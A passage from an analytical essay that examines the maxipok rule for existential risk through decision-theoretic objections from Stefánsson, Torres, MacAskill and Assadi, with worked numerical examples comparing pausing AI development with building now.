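The two aims can favor different policies. In an invented case, danger A has a probability of 50% and danger B, which is independent of A, has a probability of 20%. The budget can cover only one of two programs:

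| Program | Risk of A | Risk of B | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 0.70 | 60% |
| Reduce A | 40% | 20% | 0.60 | 52% |
| Reduce B | 50% | 8% | 0.58 | 54% |

The program against B removes 12 points of risk in total and the program against A removes 10, so the program against B is better if one catastrophe can follow another. If catastrophes are terminal, half the benefit of the program against B goes to worlds that A destroys anyway, and the program against A is better. Extinction is terminal, so a follower of maxipok should use the last column.

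Steel and Bartha argue that their model, which gives absolute priority to lowering the probability of catastrophe, can still support a balanced division of money between disaster prevention and other concerns. One reason is that the priority applies to long-run risk. A society that spent everything on defenses today might become too poor or too unstable to deal with later dangers, so funding schools and hospitals could itself lower the probability of catastrophe.

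Another reason would be that further spending on prevention no longer reduces the risk, so the probabilities tie and the choice depends on the second level. But exact ties are rare. If another billion dollars would lower the risk by one in a trillion, the strict rule requires spending it on prevention, whatever else it could buy.

### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that anyone who gives avoiding catastrophe lexical priority must accept at least one of three bad results: the smallest possible difference may have enormous consequences, the rule may permit choices that go in a circle, or it may forbid every available option.

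He illustrates the first result with a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts expect at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and the government concludes that the economic gain from staying open outweighs the harm. Then the least reliable expert predicts 10,000. Because he might be right, no economic gain can now justify staying open, even though his prediction is only one patient above the earlier maximum.

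Stefánsson considers a possible defence, that the last patient matters because he exceeds the hospitals' capacity, and finds it too weak. If there are 9,999 beds for 10,000 patients, the average patient has a one in 10,000 chance of going without care, which hardly explains such an extreme change in policy.

The defender has a better answer if the catastrophe is extinction. Stefánsson grants that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, so that the step from one to the other on the scale of harm is more than one additional death. Not every existential catastrophe has such a clear boundary, and his other version of the argument applies even to those that do, because it concerns the probability of the catastrophe.

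Before the first test run of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and other critics feared that it might create a black hole that would end humanity. CERN, which operates the collider, found no danger, and courts dismissed lawsuits against the project. Stefánsson thinks that CERN and the courts were right to let the project proceed, but could not have been absolutely certain that Rössler was wrong. If his arguments raised the probability of extinction at all, lexical priority would have required cancelling the experiment regardless of its benefits. Other extinction risks do not change this, since the rule still favors whichever option has the lower total probability of extinction.

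A follower of maxipok could respond that new physics might help humanity avoid some other catastrophe, and that this could outweigh the danger of a black hole. She may be right, because only the total risk matters to her. But her verdict on the experiment would then depend on a guess about which of two tiny effects is larger, and would give no weight to the discoveries themselves.

A more natural response is to ignore differences in risk that are too small to matter. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) shows, in a theorem that builds on Peterson's, that this leads to the second bad result. Suppose, for example, that the chooser prefers the safer option when the risks differ by more than one percentage point, and otherwise decides by expected value.

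| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 60 |
| B | 4.8% | 65 |
| C | 5.6% | 70 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because each step adds only 0.8 points of risk. But C is 1.6 points riskier than A, so she prefers A to C, and whichever option she picks, she prefers another one.

She could instead ignore any total risk below a fixed threshold. This would stop her preferences from going in a circle, but Stefánsson points out that she would have to evaluate all her policies together. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a government considers ten projects, each with an independent 0.2% risk of catastrophe. It may approve each project on its own, but the ten together carry a risk of about 2%, which is above the threshold. Such a threshold also does not help in choosing between Pause and Build now, since the risks of both are far above it.

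A sharp threshold also brings back the first bad result, because an increase in risk from just below the line to just above it decides the choice. A vague threshold can make the choices circular again, as Stefánsson shows with an example in which God offers a government a series of ever larger increases in national income, each at a slightly higher risk of extinction. Suppose a risk of one in a billion is clearly negligible, one in a thousand is clearly not, and each offer adds one in a billion. If so small an addition never turns a negligible risk into a serious one, the government should prefer each offer to the one before it. But after about a million offers the risk reaches one in a thousand, so the government should also prefer the first offer to the last.

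The government could stop somewhere in the middle, where it is unclear whether the next risk is still negligible. If the rule permits either accepting the next offer or keeping the previous one in unclear cases, it still permits choosing in a circle. If it permits neither, the government has no permitted option, although it must do one or the other.

The most consistent reply is to accept the first bad result. A follower of maxipok who ignores no difference in probability, however small, never chooses in a circle and is never paralyzed, because she ranks options by their probability of catastrophe and uses expected value only to break exact ties. Stefánsson suspects that defenders of the lexical model would accept this result, at least for extinction. He also concedes that his examples require unrealistically exact predictions, and that in practice people may often do better with the lexical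 model than by trying to calculate expected utilities. Real estimates of existential risk are seldom precise enough to show a difference of one in a million.

But a large, finite penalty works just as well in those practical cases and avoids all three results. With the penalty of 10,000, an additional risk of one in a million lowers an option's score by 0.01 points, so a modest benefit can outweigh it. Options still form one consistent ranking, and at least one is always permissible. Unlike strict priority, a finite penalty requires the chooser to specify how bad a catastrophe is. That may be hard, but the difficulty is a weak reason to treat the smallest increase in risk as worse than losing any benefit, however large.

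### Reversing the order

A precautionary rule could also be applied after expected utility has narrowed the options. Stewart suggests first keeping only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one set of probabilities that the evidence permits. The philosopher Isaac Levi calls these options E-admissible. The precautionary rule then chooses among them. Stewart mainly discusses a rule that picks the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest, but he notes that PP(δ), or a stronger version of it, could also serve as the tie-breaker.

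In the previous section's example of unknown risks, the risk was t under Build now and 0.4t under Pause, and Build now had the higher expected value only when t was below about one third. If the evidence puts t between 5% and 20%, only Build now is E-admissible, and the chooser should build. If it puts t between 5% and 50%, both are E-admissible, and maxipok breaks the tie in favor of Pause, which is safer at every value of t. Stewart's main rule also favors Pause in this case, because its lowest possible expected value is 51.2, compared with 41.5 for Build now.

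In this arrangement maxipok can never select an option that expected value rules out under all permissible probabilities. It also functions as a second rule, whereas in the combination with maximin it decides everything. But it does not affect the choice when the probabilities are precise and one option has the highest expected value. With the original numbers, the chooser would pick Build now. Someone who thinks safety should come first will not accept that, and Stewart acknowledges that strong supporters of precaution may prefer the order that Bartha and his colleagues use.

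### Great harm for a slight reduction in risk

In *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (2017), the philosopher Émile Torres answers yes, with an argument about space settlement. In the comments, Torres reasons that the aim of avoiding existential catastrophe is to reach technological maturity, which would require colonizing space. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), which discusses an article Torres published that year, colonization could lead to catastrophic wars between the new civilizations, so the longer humanity delays it the better. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

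Even if Torres is right about the wars, the objection may not count against maxipok. Wars that permanently destroyed humanity's prospects would be an existential catastrophe, so a follower of maxipok would have to include their probability and might therefore oppose colonization. The rule is at fault only if the wars cause immense suffering but leave the future good enough to count as OK. A strict follower would then accept that suffering for even the smallest reduction in the probability of catastrophe.

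The same problem can arise on Earth. Suppose there are two ways to enforce a pause. The peaceful way leaves a 4% risk of existential catastrophe, while the violent way leaves a 3.99% risk but kills a billion people, a loss from which humanity later recovers completely. Strict maxipok requires the violent way. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a similar tradeoff in which safety requires a permanent authoritarian world government.

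Giving up lexical priority does not by itself remove this problem. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, as in Bostrom's smallest estimate, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 10¹² lives in expectation, a thousand times the billion killed. If the expected number of future lives is only 4 × 10⁹, as it is on Thorstad's assumption of a 20% risk per century, the same reduction saves 400,000 lives, and the killing cannot be justified even by counting expected lives. Many people would reject the killing on either estimate because they believe that we may not kill a billion people for such a gain.

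Torres later made a related complaint in *The Case Against Longtermism*. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* describes it as the objection that saving thousands of people is morally different from cutting a risk from 0.001% to 0.0001%. It replies that concern for the long-term future does not depend on such tiny changes, because good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1–10%. This is a reasonable defense of working on existential risk, but not of the strict version of maxipok, which gives tiny reductions the same priority as large ones.

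Bostrom's own version does not have this consequence, because he meant it only as a rule of thumb. Someone who follows it as one can refuse the violent pause, let physicists run their collider and choose the better of two equally safe options. These exceptions do not refute a rule of thumb, as long as it leads to good choices most of the time.

However, she also has to decide when to make an exception, and maxipok has no rule for that. The violent pause is an easy case. Build now is harder, because its expected value is 13.6 points higher than Pause's but its risk is six percentage points higher. An exception is justified only if a catastrophe deserves a penalty below about 227, and she can't decide whether it does without weighing safety against the quality of the future.

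## The objection that maxipok ignores how good the surviving futures are

Maxipok's disregard for the quality of the surviving futures does no harm if they are equally good under every option. They aren't equally good in the three-option example, and the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi argue that real options can differ in the same way.

### Splitting the gain in two

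In *Beyond Existential Risk*, which came out in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi measure each action against a baseline in which one simply wastes one's time or money. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K the value given survival, meaning the expected value of the future on the assumption that none occurs. If a catastrophe is worth 0, an option's expected value is P × K, which one can picture as the area of a rectangle P wide and K high. An option x can beat the baseline b by making the rectangle wider or taller:

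gain = Px × Kx − Pb × Kb = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact, the gain from changing the probability of catastrophe. They call the second term trajectory impact, the gain from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The baseline is Build now, which has a P of 0.90 and a K of 75/0.90, or about 83.3. Pause has a P of 0.96 and a K of about 64.0, and Single project has a P of 0.80 and a K of 60.

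| Moving from Build now to | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | +5.0 | −18.6 | −13.6 |
| Single project | −8.3 | −18.7 | −27.0 |

Pause gains 5 points from being safer and loses 18.6 because its surviving futures are worse. Kb is the same in every row, so if Kb is positive, ranking options by existential impact is the same as ranking them by P. Someone who follows maxipok in effect uses only the first column of numbers.

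The size of each part depends on which option is the baseline. If we measure from Pause to Build now instead, the existential impact is −3.8 and the trajectory impact is +17.4. The total still favors Build now by 13.6 points.

### How much quality a safer option can give up

Option x has a higher expected value than b if Px × Kx is greater than Pb × Kb. For positive values, this means

Kx/Kb > Pb/Px.

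If x is safer, the right-hand side is below 1, so x can be the better option even if it leads to somewhat worse futures. For Pause and Build now, the right-hand side is 0.90/0.96 = 0.9375. Choosing Pause could therefore lower the value given survival by up to 6.25%, from 83.3 to 78.1, before Pause had the lower expected value. In the example, the value falls by 23%, so Build now has the higher expected value.

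| Risk under the riskier option | Risk under the safer option | Largest acceptable loss of K |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% |

Eliminating a risk never justifies giving up a larger share of K than the risk itself. Someone who faces a 20% chance of catastrophe and chooses by expected value should refuse to give up a quarter of the future's value, even for perfect safety. The last row looks different because cutting the risk from 90% to 80% doubles the chance of an OK outcome. The closer humanity is to certain catastrophe, the more quality it is worth giving up for each percentage point of safety.

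Later risks that both options leave unchanged cancel in the ratio. But the value of a catastrophe matters, because the condition measures K from that value. Arzac's formula gives a penalty of about 227, which puts a catastrophe at about −227. Measured from there, the surviving futures are worth about 291 under Pause and 310 under Build now, and the difference between them shrinks to exactly the acceptable 6.25%. So a person who thinks catastrophes are much worse than an empty universe will agree with maxipok more often.

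### A world government that prevents extinction

In MacAskill and Assadi's own case, Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite under a strong central authority. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten its control over citizens, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at every future time.

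If the future without a world government is worth 1, the expected values are

- No world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- World government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Forming the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Maxipok favors forming it, although that is the worse option. Maxipok would be right only if the permanent loss were under 1%.

One could object that the case leaves out every other danger. Suppose the total existential risk is 20% and bioterrorism is only a small part of it. If the world government affects no other risk, the acceptable loss is still 1%. But a world government might well also prevent wars or dangerous races between countries. To make up for a 5% loss of value, it would have to reduce the total risk from 20% to about 15.8%. It could also add new risks, since an authoritarian regime that lasts forever might ruin humanity's prospects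 instead of lowering their value by only 5%.

It is also hard to know whether the loss is 5%. It may be 1%, or greater unity may even be a benefit. This uncertainty is only a limited defense of maxipok, because expected value depends only on the average. If the governments think that any loss between 0% and 10% is equally likely, the average is 5% and they should still refuse. They should accept only if the expected loss is below 1%, and ignorance alone gives them no reason to put it that low.

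### Lasting changes short of catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had raised the underlying objection in 2013. He distinguished events that would have happened sooner or later anyway from events that set the world on a different course. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have. But the US Constitution came from a particular group of men who could easily have written a different document, and their successors have found it hard to change. Beckstead used the term "trajectory change" for a lasting shift in how the world develops. By this definition, preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change.

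Beckstead accepted that the long-term future matters most, but he thought Bostrom's argument from its size did not show that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Preventing extinction is obviously better than making the future one millionth better, but choosing what to work on also depends on how hard each improvement is and how many people are already working on it. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* traces the mistake to inferring that, because the future is worth a vast amount if we survive and almost nothing if we don't, an action's value is proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival. This inference is valid only if the action does not change K, the value of the future if we survive.

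MacAskill and Assadi look for trajectory changes in moments of lock-in, when some distribution of power, set of values or institution becomes effectively permanent. They think the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be such a moment. People could try to improve the outcome, for instance by preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. They could also delay lock-in by requiring governments to reauthorize major treaties at intervals or by temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

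Their list also includes international limits on AI development, because a delay would give humanity more time to deliberate. A real pause might therefore raise K, although the three-option example assumes that it lowers K. If it did raise K, Pause would be safer and lead to better futures, so maxipok and expected value would lead to the same choice.

All of this assumes that such changes last. Someone might hold that the effects of wars, dictatorships and even changes in moral values eventually fade, so that only catastrophes affect the far future. K would then be nearly the same under every option. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence skepticism and answer that it supports a different rule from maxipok. If dictatorships always end, a permanent dictatorship is no longer a possible catastrophe. The rule would be to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives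 in some form, even as a civilization of machines that had killed all humans. In the three-option example, the halt and the authority's misrule would eventually end, and the badly programmed superintelligence could continue civilization without us. None of the three catastrophes would count as the end of human-originating civilization, so the rule would rank the options equal.

MacAskill and Assadi also think persistence skepticism is probably false. An AGI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. Even a short-lived regime could matter if it holds power when such technology arrives. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but their argument depends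 on technologies that nobody has built yet.

In a later comment, MacAskill gives a probability of under 1% to an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and more than 50% to an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization. The first figure is so low partly because he expects an AI that took power from humanity to settle space itself, so it is not an estimate of existential risk, which includes worthless futures under AI control. He concedes that the second figure would be lower if it covered only predictable effects.

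Only predictable effects matter when choosing between two options. Beckstead remarked that no one could have foreseen the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. An effect that is as likely to improve the future as to worsen it by the same amount adds nothing to the expected value of either option. So if the chooser has no idea whether Pause or Build now leads to better surviving futures, she should use the same K for both. The safer option then has the higher expected value, and maxipok selects it too.

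### What surviving futures could still gain

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts numbers on how much value is at stake in K. The essay opens a series by Forethought on making good futures better. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, but that the future it then gets is on average only 10% as good as the best feasible one. These figures are close to his own views. Measured as shares of the value of the best feasible future, the possible gains are

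- from removing all risk of catastrophe: 0.20 × 10% = 2%
- from making every surviving future as good as possible: 0.80 × 90% = 72%

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the entire risk, since 0.80 × 12.5% = 10%. This reverses the comparison in the third row of the earlier table, where eliminating a 20% risk is worth a fifth of K.

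Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) works through the comparison for other estimates. With S for the probability of surviving and F for the average value of a surviving future, as a fraction of the best feasible one, the ratio of the two gains is

S × (1 − F) / [F × (1 − S)].

| Chance of surviving (S) | Average value if we survive (F) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
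| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

After allowing for uncertainty, Forethought settles on a ratio of about 100. This figure depends heavily on the definition of "best feasible" as a future at the 99.99th percentile of one's own expectations. A person who thinks a few extremely good futures are possible will therefore get a low F and a high ratio, even if she expects a typical surviving future to be wonderful by today's standards.

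The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems, not what an extra year of work on either would achieve. The supplement estimates that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than preventing catastrophes, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. For example, a company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own, whereas rules for space or for the rights of digital minds often need agreement between governments. MacAskill calls low tractability the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority.

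Another complication is that the worlds that need saving may be worse than average. In the supplement's illustration, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an average future worth 19% of the best feasible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and an average future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, the chance that the world was badly run is 95%, so the future she saved is worth 1.9% of the best feasible one on average.

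A negative trajectory impact in the decomposition doesn't always mean that an option does harm. In the illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and K is about 12.0%. Removing all the risk raises the chance of survival to 100% but lowers K to 10%, because a larger share of the surviving worlds are now badly run, although no individual future gets worse. The existential impact is +2.4% and the trajectory impact is −2.0%, so the total gain is about 0.4%. Removing the risk is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than its existential impact suggests.

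The ratio of 36 or 100 is of little help in choosing between Pause and Build now. Surviving futures might fall far short of the best under both options and still be almost equally good. If K were 10% of the best feasible value under Build now and 9.9% under Pause, it would be only 1% lower under Pause. Pause would then be clearly better, because its K would have to be 6.25% lower for the two options to tie. The chooser needs to know how much K differs between her options, but the estimates in the series measure how far a typical future falls short of the best one.

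### A precise version of the rule

A single counterexample can't refute a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi formulate a claim that could be true or false. They propose that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving at least 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" at least 88%.

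The three-option example is a counterexample to this version. With Single project as the baseline, Build now has an overall impact of 27 and Pause has 13.4, so only Build now is near-best. But Build now has an existential impact of 6.0 and Pause has 9.6, so Build now achieves only 62.5% of the greatest possible existential impact, well short of 88%.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that the claim would hold if Dichotomy were true, along with some modest assumptions, because differences in K would then be small. They reject Dichotomy and therefore the claim. But even if the claim were true, it would not be enough to justify using maxipok as a tie-breaker, as an invented case shows:

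| Option | Chance of an OK outcome | K | Existential impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 90% | 100 | 20 | 65 |
| B | 90.5% | 50 | 20.25 | 20.25 |

The claim holds in this case because option A, the best overall, achieves almost 99% of the greatest possible existential impact. Yet a strict follower of maxipok picks B because it is half a percentage point safer, and gets less than a third of A's overall impact. The claim guarantees that the best options are fairly safe, but she would need a guarantee that the safest option is close to the best.

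### Rules of thumb and single decisions

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that calling maxipok false is a "type error", because a heuristic is neither true nor false. He thinks one should ask how often it gives good answers compared with the other heuristics people might reasonably use. He doubts that he would have accepted MacAskill and Assadi's precise version even when he broadly believed in maxipok. To give up the heuristic, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just a proof that they exist.

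Bostrom had replied similarly to Beckstead. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts to only "do what is best", and that an analytic philosopher could stop there, "having achieved perfect sterility". The same complaint applies to the rule to maximize P × K, which is of little use to someone who can't estimate K. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on, because governments with opposed ideas of a good future can still cooperate to prevent the end of the world.

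MacAskill and Assadi's paper offers part of an answer in the rival heuristic at its end. They suggest trying to prevent bad lock-ins and improve those that happen anyway, and prioritizing any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges these suggestions but complains that MacAskill and Assadi never argue that following them would work better than following maxipok. He has a point, because recognizing a 0.1% change in the value of the entire future seems at least as hard as estimating a risk. But maxipok can be hard to apply too. A reader of Forethought's summary of the paper objects that we don't know whether stopping AI development or continuing it would reduce existential risk.

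Other proposals would supplement maxipok instead of replacing it. *Beyond Maxipok* recommends working towards a world with a good process of reflection, which could steer humanity to a great outcome. MacAskill calls a similar goal "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low and society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Among OK outcomes, someone with this goal would prefer those that leave more futures open, whereas a follower of maxipok would have no preference.

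Cotton-Barratt's defense works best when people use maxipok to set priorities. A foundation that favors work on existential risk makes hundreds of grants, and it can do well overall even if some of the money would have achieved more elsewhere. But a tie-breaker has to settle a single choice, and a decision like the one between Build now and Pause may not come up again.

How often it settles such choices correctly depends on how much K varies. Suppose that K under the safer option is equally likely to lie anywhere within a certain distance of K under the riskier one. By the agreement condition, the safer option then turns out to be the better one this often:

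| K differs by at most | Risk falls from 10% to 4% | Risk falls from 1% to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 60% |
| 20% | 66% | 53% |
| 50% | 56% | 51% |

If the surviving futures could differ by 50%, a follower of maxipok does little better than someone who tosses a coin. She still makes the right choice given what she knows, because K is the same on average under both options and the safer one therefore has the higher expected value. She makes a mistake only if she has evidence about K and ignores it. In the three-option example and in Strong World Government, the description of the case includes that evidence. Maxipok is meant to save people from having to estimate K, so it has no advantage once they have the estimate.

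She might still ignore an estimate she doesn't trust. Companies that want to build superintelligence have an interest in describing the wonderful futures it could bring, and nobody can check those descriptions in advance. The same companies could understate the risk of catastrophe, but engineers can at least test for some of the ways a system might fail. If she gives no weight to claims about K, she can't be misled by false promises, but she also disregards honest warnings, such as the warning that a world government would be permanently authoritarian. Whether she should accept that trade-off depends on how widely the values of surviving futures actually vary.

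## Whether likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless

Someone who follows maxipok loses little by ignoring K, the value of the future given survival, if K is nearly the same under all their options. Much of the dispute over maxipok therefore depends on how much likely futures vary in value.

Bostrom stated this condition in 2013, in a reply to Beckstead that MacAskill and Assadi quote. In his view, the concept of existential risk is most useful when plausible futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. If many roughly equally plausible scenarios vary continuously in value, the concept is less useful and a more complicated calculation is needed. He thought extinction fits the two-category picture well. But he allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the long-term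 outcome might vary with them.

### Two clusters

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's remark into a claim they call Dichotomy, which concerns the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. Whatever we do, that difference is very likely to be either near zero or large and positive. Both outcomes have a substantial probability, and there is very little probability of anything in between.

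Maxipok doesn't follow from this alone. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions, which they consider fairly innocuous and do not challenge. One is that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. The other is that moving an outcome within a cluster gains very little compared with the distance between the clusters.

A short calculation shows how much protection narrow clusters give. Suppose that every catastrophe has value 0 and that every OK outcome is worth between (1 − w)V and V, so w is the relative width of the upper cluster. Let x be the safest option and y any other. Then Px is at least Py, Kx is at least (1 − w)V and Ky is at most V, so

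Px × Kx ≥ (1 − w) × Px × V ≥ (1 − w) × Py × Ky.

The safest option therefore has at least a fraction 1 − w of the highest expected value available. If the best and worst OK outcomes differ by 3%, someone who follows maxipok can lose at most 3%, so she is guaranteed an option close to the best. In the three-option example, OK outcomes range from 40 to 100, so w is 60% and the guarantee is nearly useless. She actually loses 18% by choosing Pause.

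Even a narrow cluster can matter when the options differ very little in risk. The world government in the previous section removes a 1% risk of extinction, but it could still be the worse choice if the cluster is 3% wide. The first assumption is therefore important, because if nobody could change the probability of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point, we might affect the value of the future more by choosing among good futures, even if they differ only slightly.

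Dichotomy looks implausible at first. If one person becomes dictator of a permanently stable world regime, the resulting society could apparently have any value from the worst to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wants. There are three arguments that the middle of this range is nevertheless unlikely.

### Convergence on a near-best future

Bostrom supported his remark by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve something like 90% of it. They compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes the planet's gravity or ends up in orbit or on the surface.

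People might converge because they eventually discover what is morally right and act on it. Cultural evolution might also push every surviving society towards the same configuration, which need not be ideal. Either would be enough for Dichotomy, because surviving futures would then be about equally good.

MacAskill and Assadi ask why there should be only one such destination. An immortal dictator with no rivals would face no evolutionary pressure. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If he suspected that moral knowledge would change his motives, he might avoid acquiring it. Even without a dictator, people could be mistaken, selfish, or constrained by earlier decisions. Future people may also understand evolutionary pressures well enough to coordinate against them.

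The best argument for convergence concerns spare wealth. People's desire for comforts weakens as they get more of them, but a desire to do good may not, since there are always more people to help. Economists can represent such a person with a quasilinear utility function,

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goods. Each additional dollar adds less to f, but about the same amount to g.

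For example, suppose f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is y divided by a million. The last dollar she spends on herself adds 1/x, and each dollar she spends on moral goods adds one millionth. She therefore spends everything on herself until her wealth reaches $1 million, and every additional dollar goes to moral goods. With $10 million she gives away 90%, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%. If her moral desire were a thousand times weaker, the threshold would be $1 billion. In a civilization with the resources of many star systems, people with even faint moral desires could devote almost everything to moral goods.

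But this argument shows only that most resources will go toward desires that don't weaken as they are met, and MacAskill and Assadi point out that these need not be moral. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. One person's wish to be the richest alive is satisfied once they are the richest, but if many people want this, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. Moral desires can also be aimed at the wrong things. For example, people could spend their surplus on endless temples to a favored god.

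A reader of Forethought's forum summary defends a weaker kind of convergence. If future people want to do what is right but are unsure what that is, pooling their evidence should bring their opinions closer together, and so too the futures they create. They might all be wrong, but their futures would be similar, which is enough for Dichotomy. The reader notes that this doesn't work for people with fixed moral aims. Sharing information won't settle a disagreement between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

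Even if convergence is likely, maxipok may favor the option with the lower expected value when the options differ in how likely they make convergence. Suppose that a surviving future is worth 95 if people converge and 30 if they do not. If the chance of convergence is 90% under Build now and 80% under Pause, a surviving future is worth 88.5 on average under Build now and 82 under Pause. Including the risk of catastrophe, the expected values are about 79.7 for Build now and 78.7 for Pause, so the ten-point difference in the chance of convergence slightly outweighs the six-point difference in risk.

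*Beyond Maxipok* suggests that great outcomes almost certainly depend on a good reflective process that steers humanity towards them. If so, survival alone doesn't put a civilization on the path to a near-best future. Somebody also has to set up that process or at least keep it possible, and options can differ in how much they help with this.

### A ceiling on value

If there is a limit to how good a future can be, and many futures come close to it, those futures are nearly equal in value. MacAskill and Assadi call this an "easy eutopia" view, because a near-best future would be fairly easy to achieve. One version is bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and applies a function f that always increases but has an upper limit:

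V = f(total wellbeing).

They mention the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as a suitable function. Its limit is 1. If we measure total wellbeing in convenient invented units, it gives these values:

| Total wellbeing | Share of the greatest possible value |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 99.5% |
| 30 | almost exactly 100% |

If near-term extinction left total wellbeing at 0.01, and any lasting civilization brought it to at least 3, all futures in which civilization lasts would be within half a percent of each other in value, even if one had ten times as much wellbeing as another.

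Many people find such a limit intuitive. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live in freedom and great happiness, science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Their common-sense intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this one for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

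That intuition supports Dichotomy less than it seems to. A person who maximizes expected value should refuse the gamble whenever the better future is less than a thousand times as good. To show that Common-sense utopia is within 5% of the best possible future, she would have to refuse even a gamble with a 95% chance of the best future and a 5% risk of extinction, and it is much less obvious that everyone would refuse that.

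A limit on value also helps with two puzzles about very small probabilities. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay an enormous sum to play. The problem of "fanaticism" is that tiny chances of enormous value can outweigh any certain benefit, as in Bostrom's example of reducing risk by 10⁻²⁰. If value has a limit, some probabilities are too small to justify a given sacrifice, however large the prize.

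But MacAskill and Assadi argue that the limit has to lie in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving futures to get close to it and high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If the present world were near the limit, a long future could add little value, and its size would no longer be a reason to protect it.

A theory with such a limit also makes the value of our actions depend on how much value the universe already contains. The happiness of ancient societies or alien civilizations could therefore affect what we should do today, though most people would consider it irrelevant.

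Alien civilizations are a problem for Dichotomy itself. Suppose they have already brought the total to 3 units in the table, and humanity could add either 0.001 or 0.002. The curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so the second future adds almost exactly twice as much value as the first. Human futures then differ in value by about the same proportion as they would without any limit.

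Bad futures are an even bigger difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future they call Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future will happen unless someone uses a technology that would either end civilization painlessly or produce a hell with ten times as many victims. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, she should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this at least fairly plausible, and they think one could always make a hell twice as bad by making it big enough. If so, there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be.

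Terrible futures would then range widely in value instead of clustering near zero, and the best available action might be to make one of them less terrible. The expected value of survival could also become negative. About 10²² star systems are accessible to us. If a utopia in one system is close to the upper limit, a hell that filled all of them could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. With the best future worth 1 and the probability of this hell written q, the expected value of survival is at most about

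1 − 10²² × q.

This is negative if q is above 10⁻²². A person who accepted all of this might conclude that she should promote extinction, which is the opposite of maxipok.

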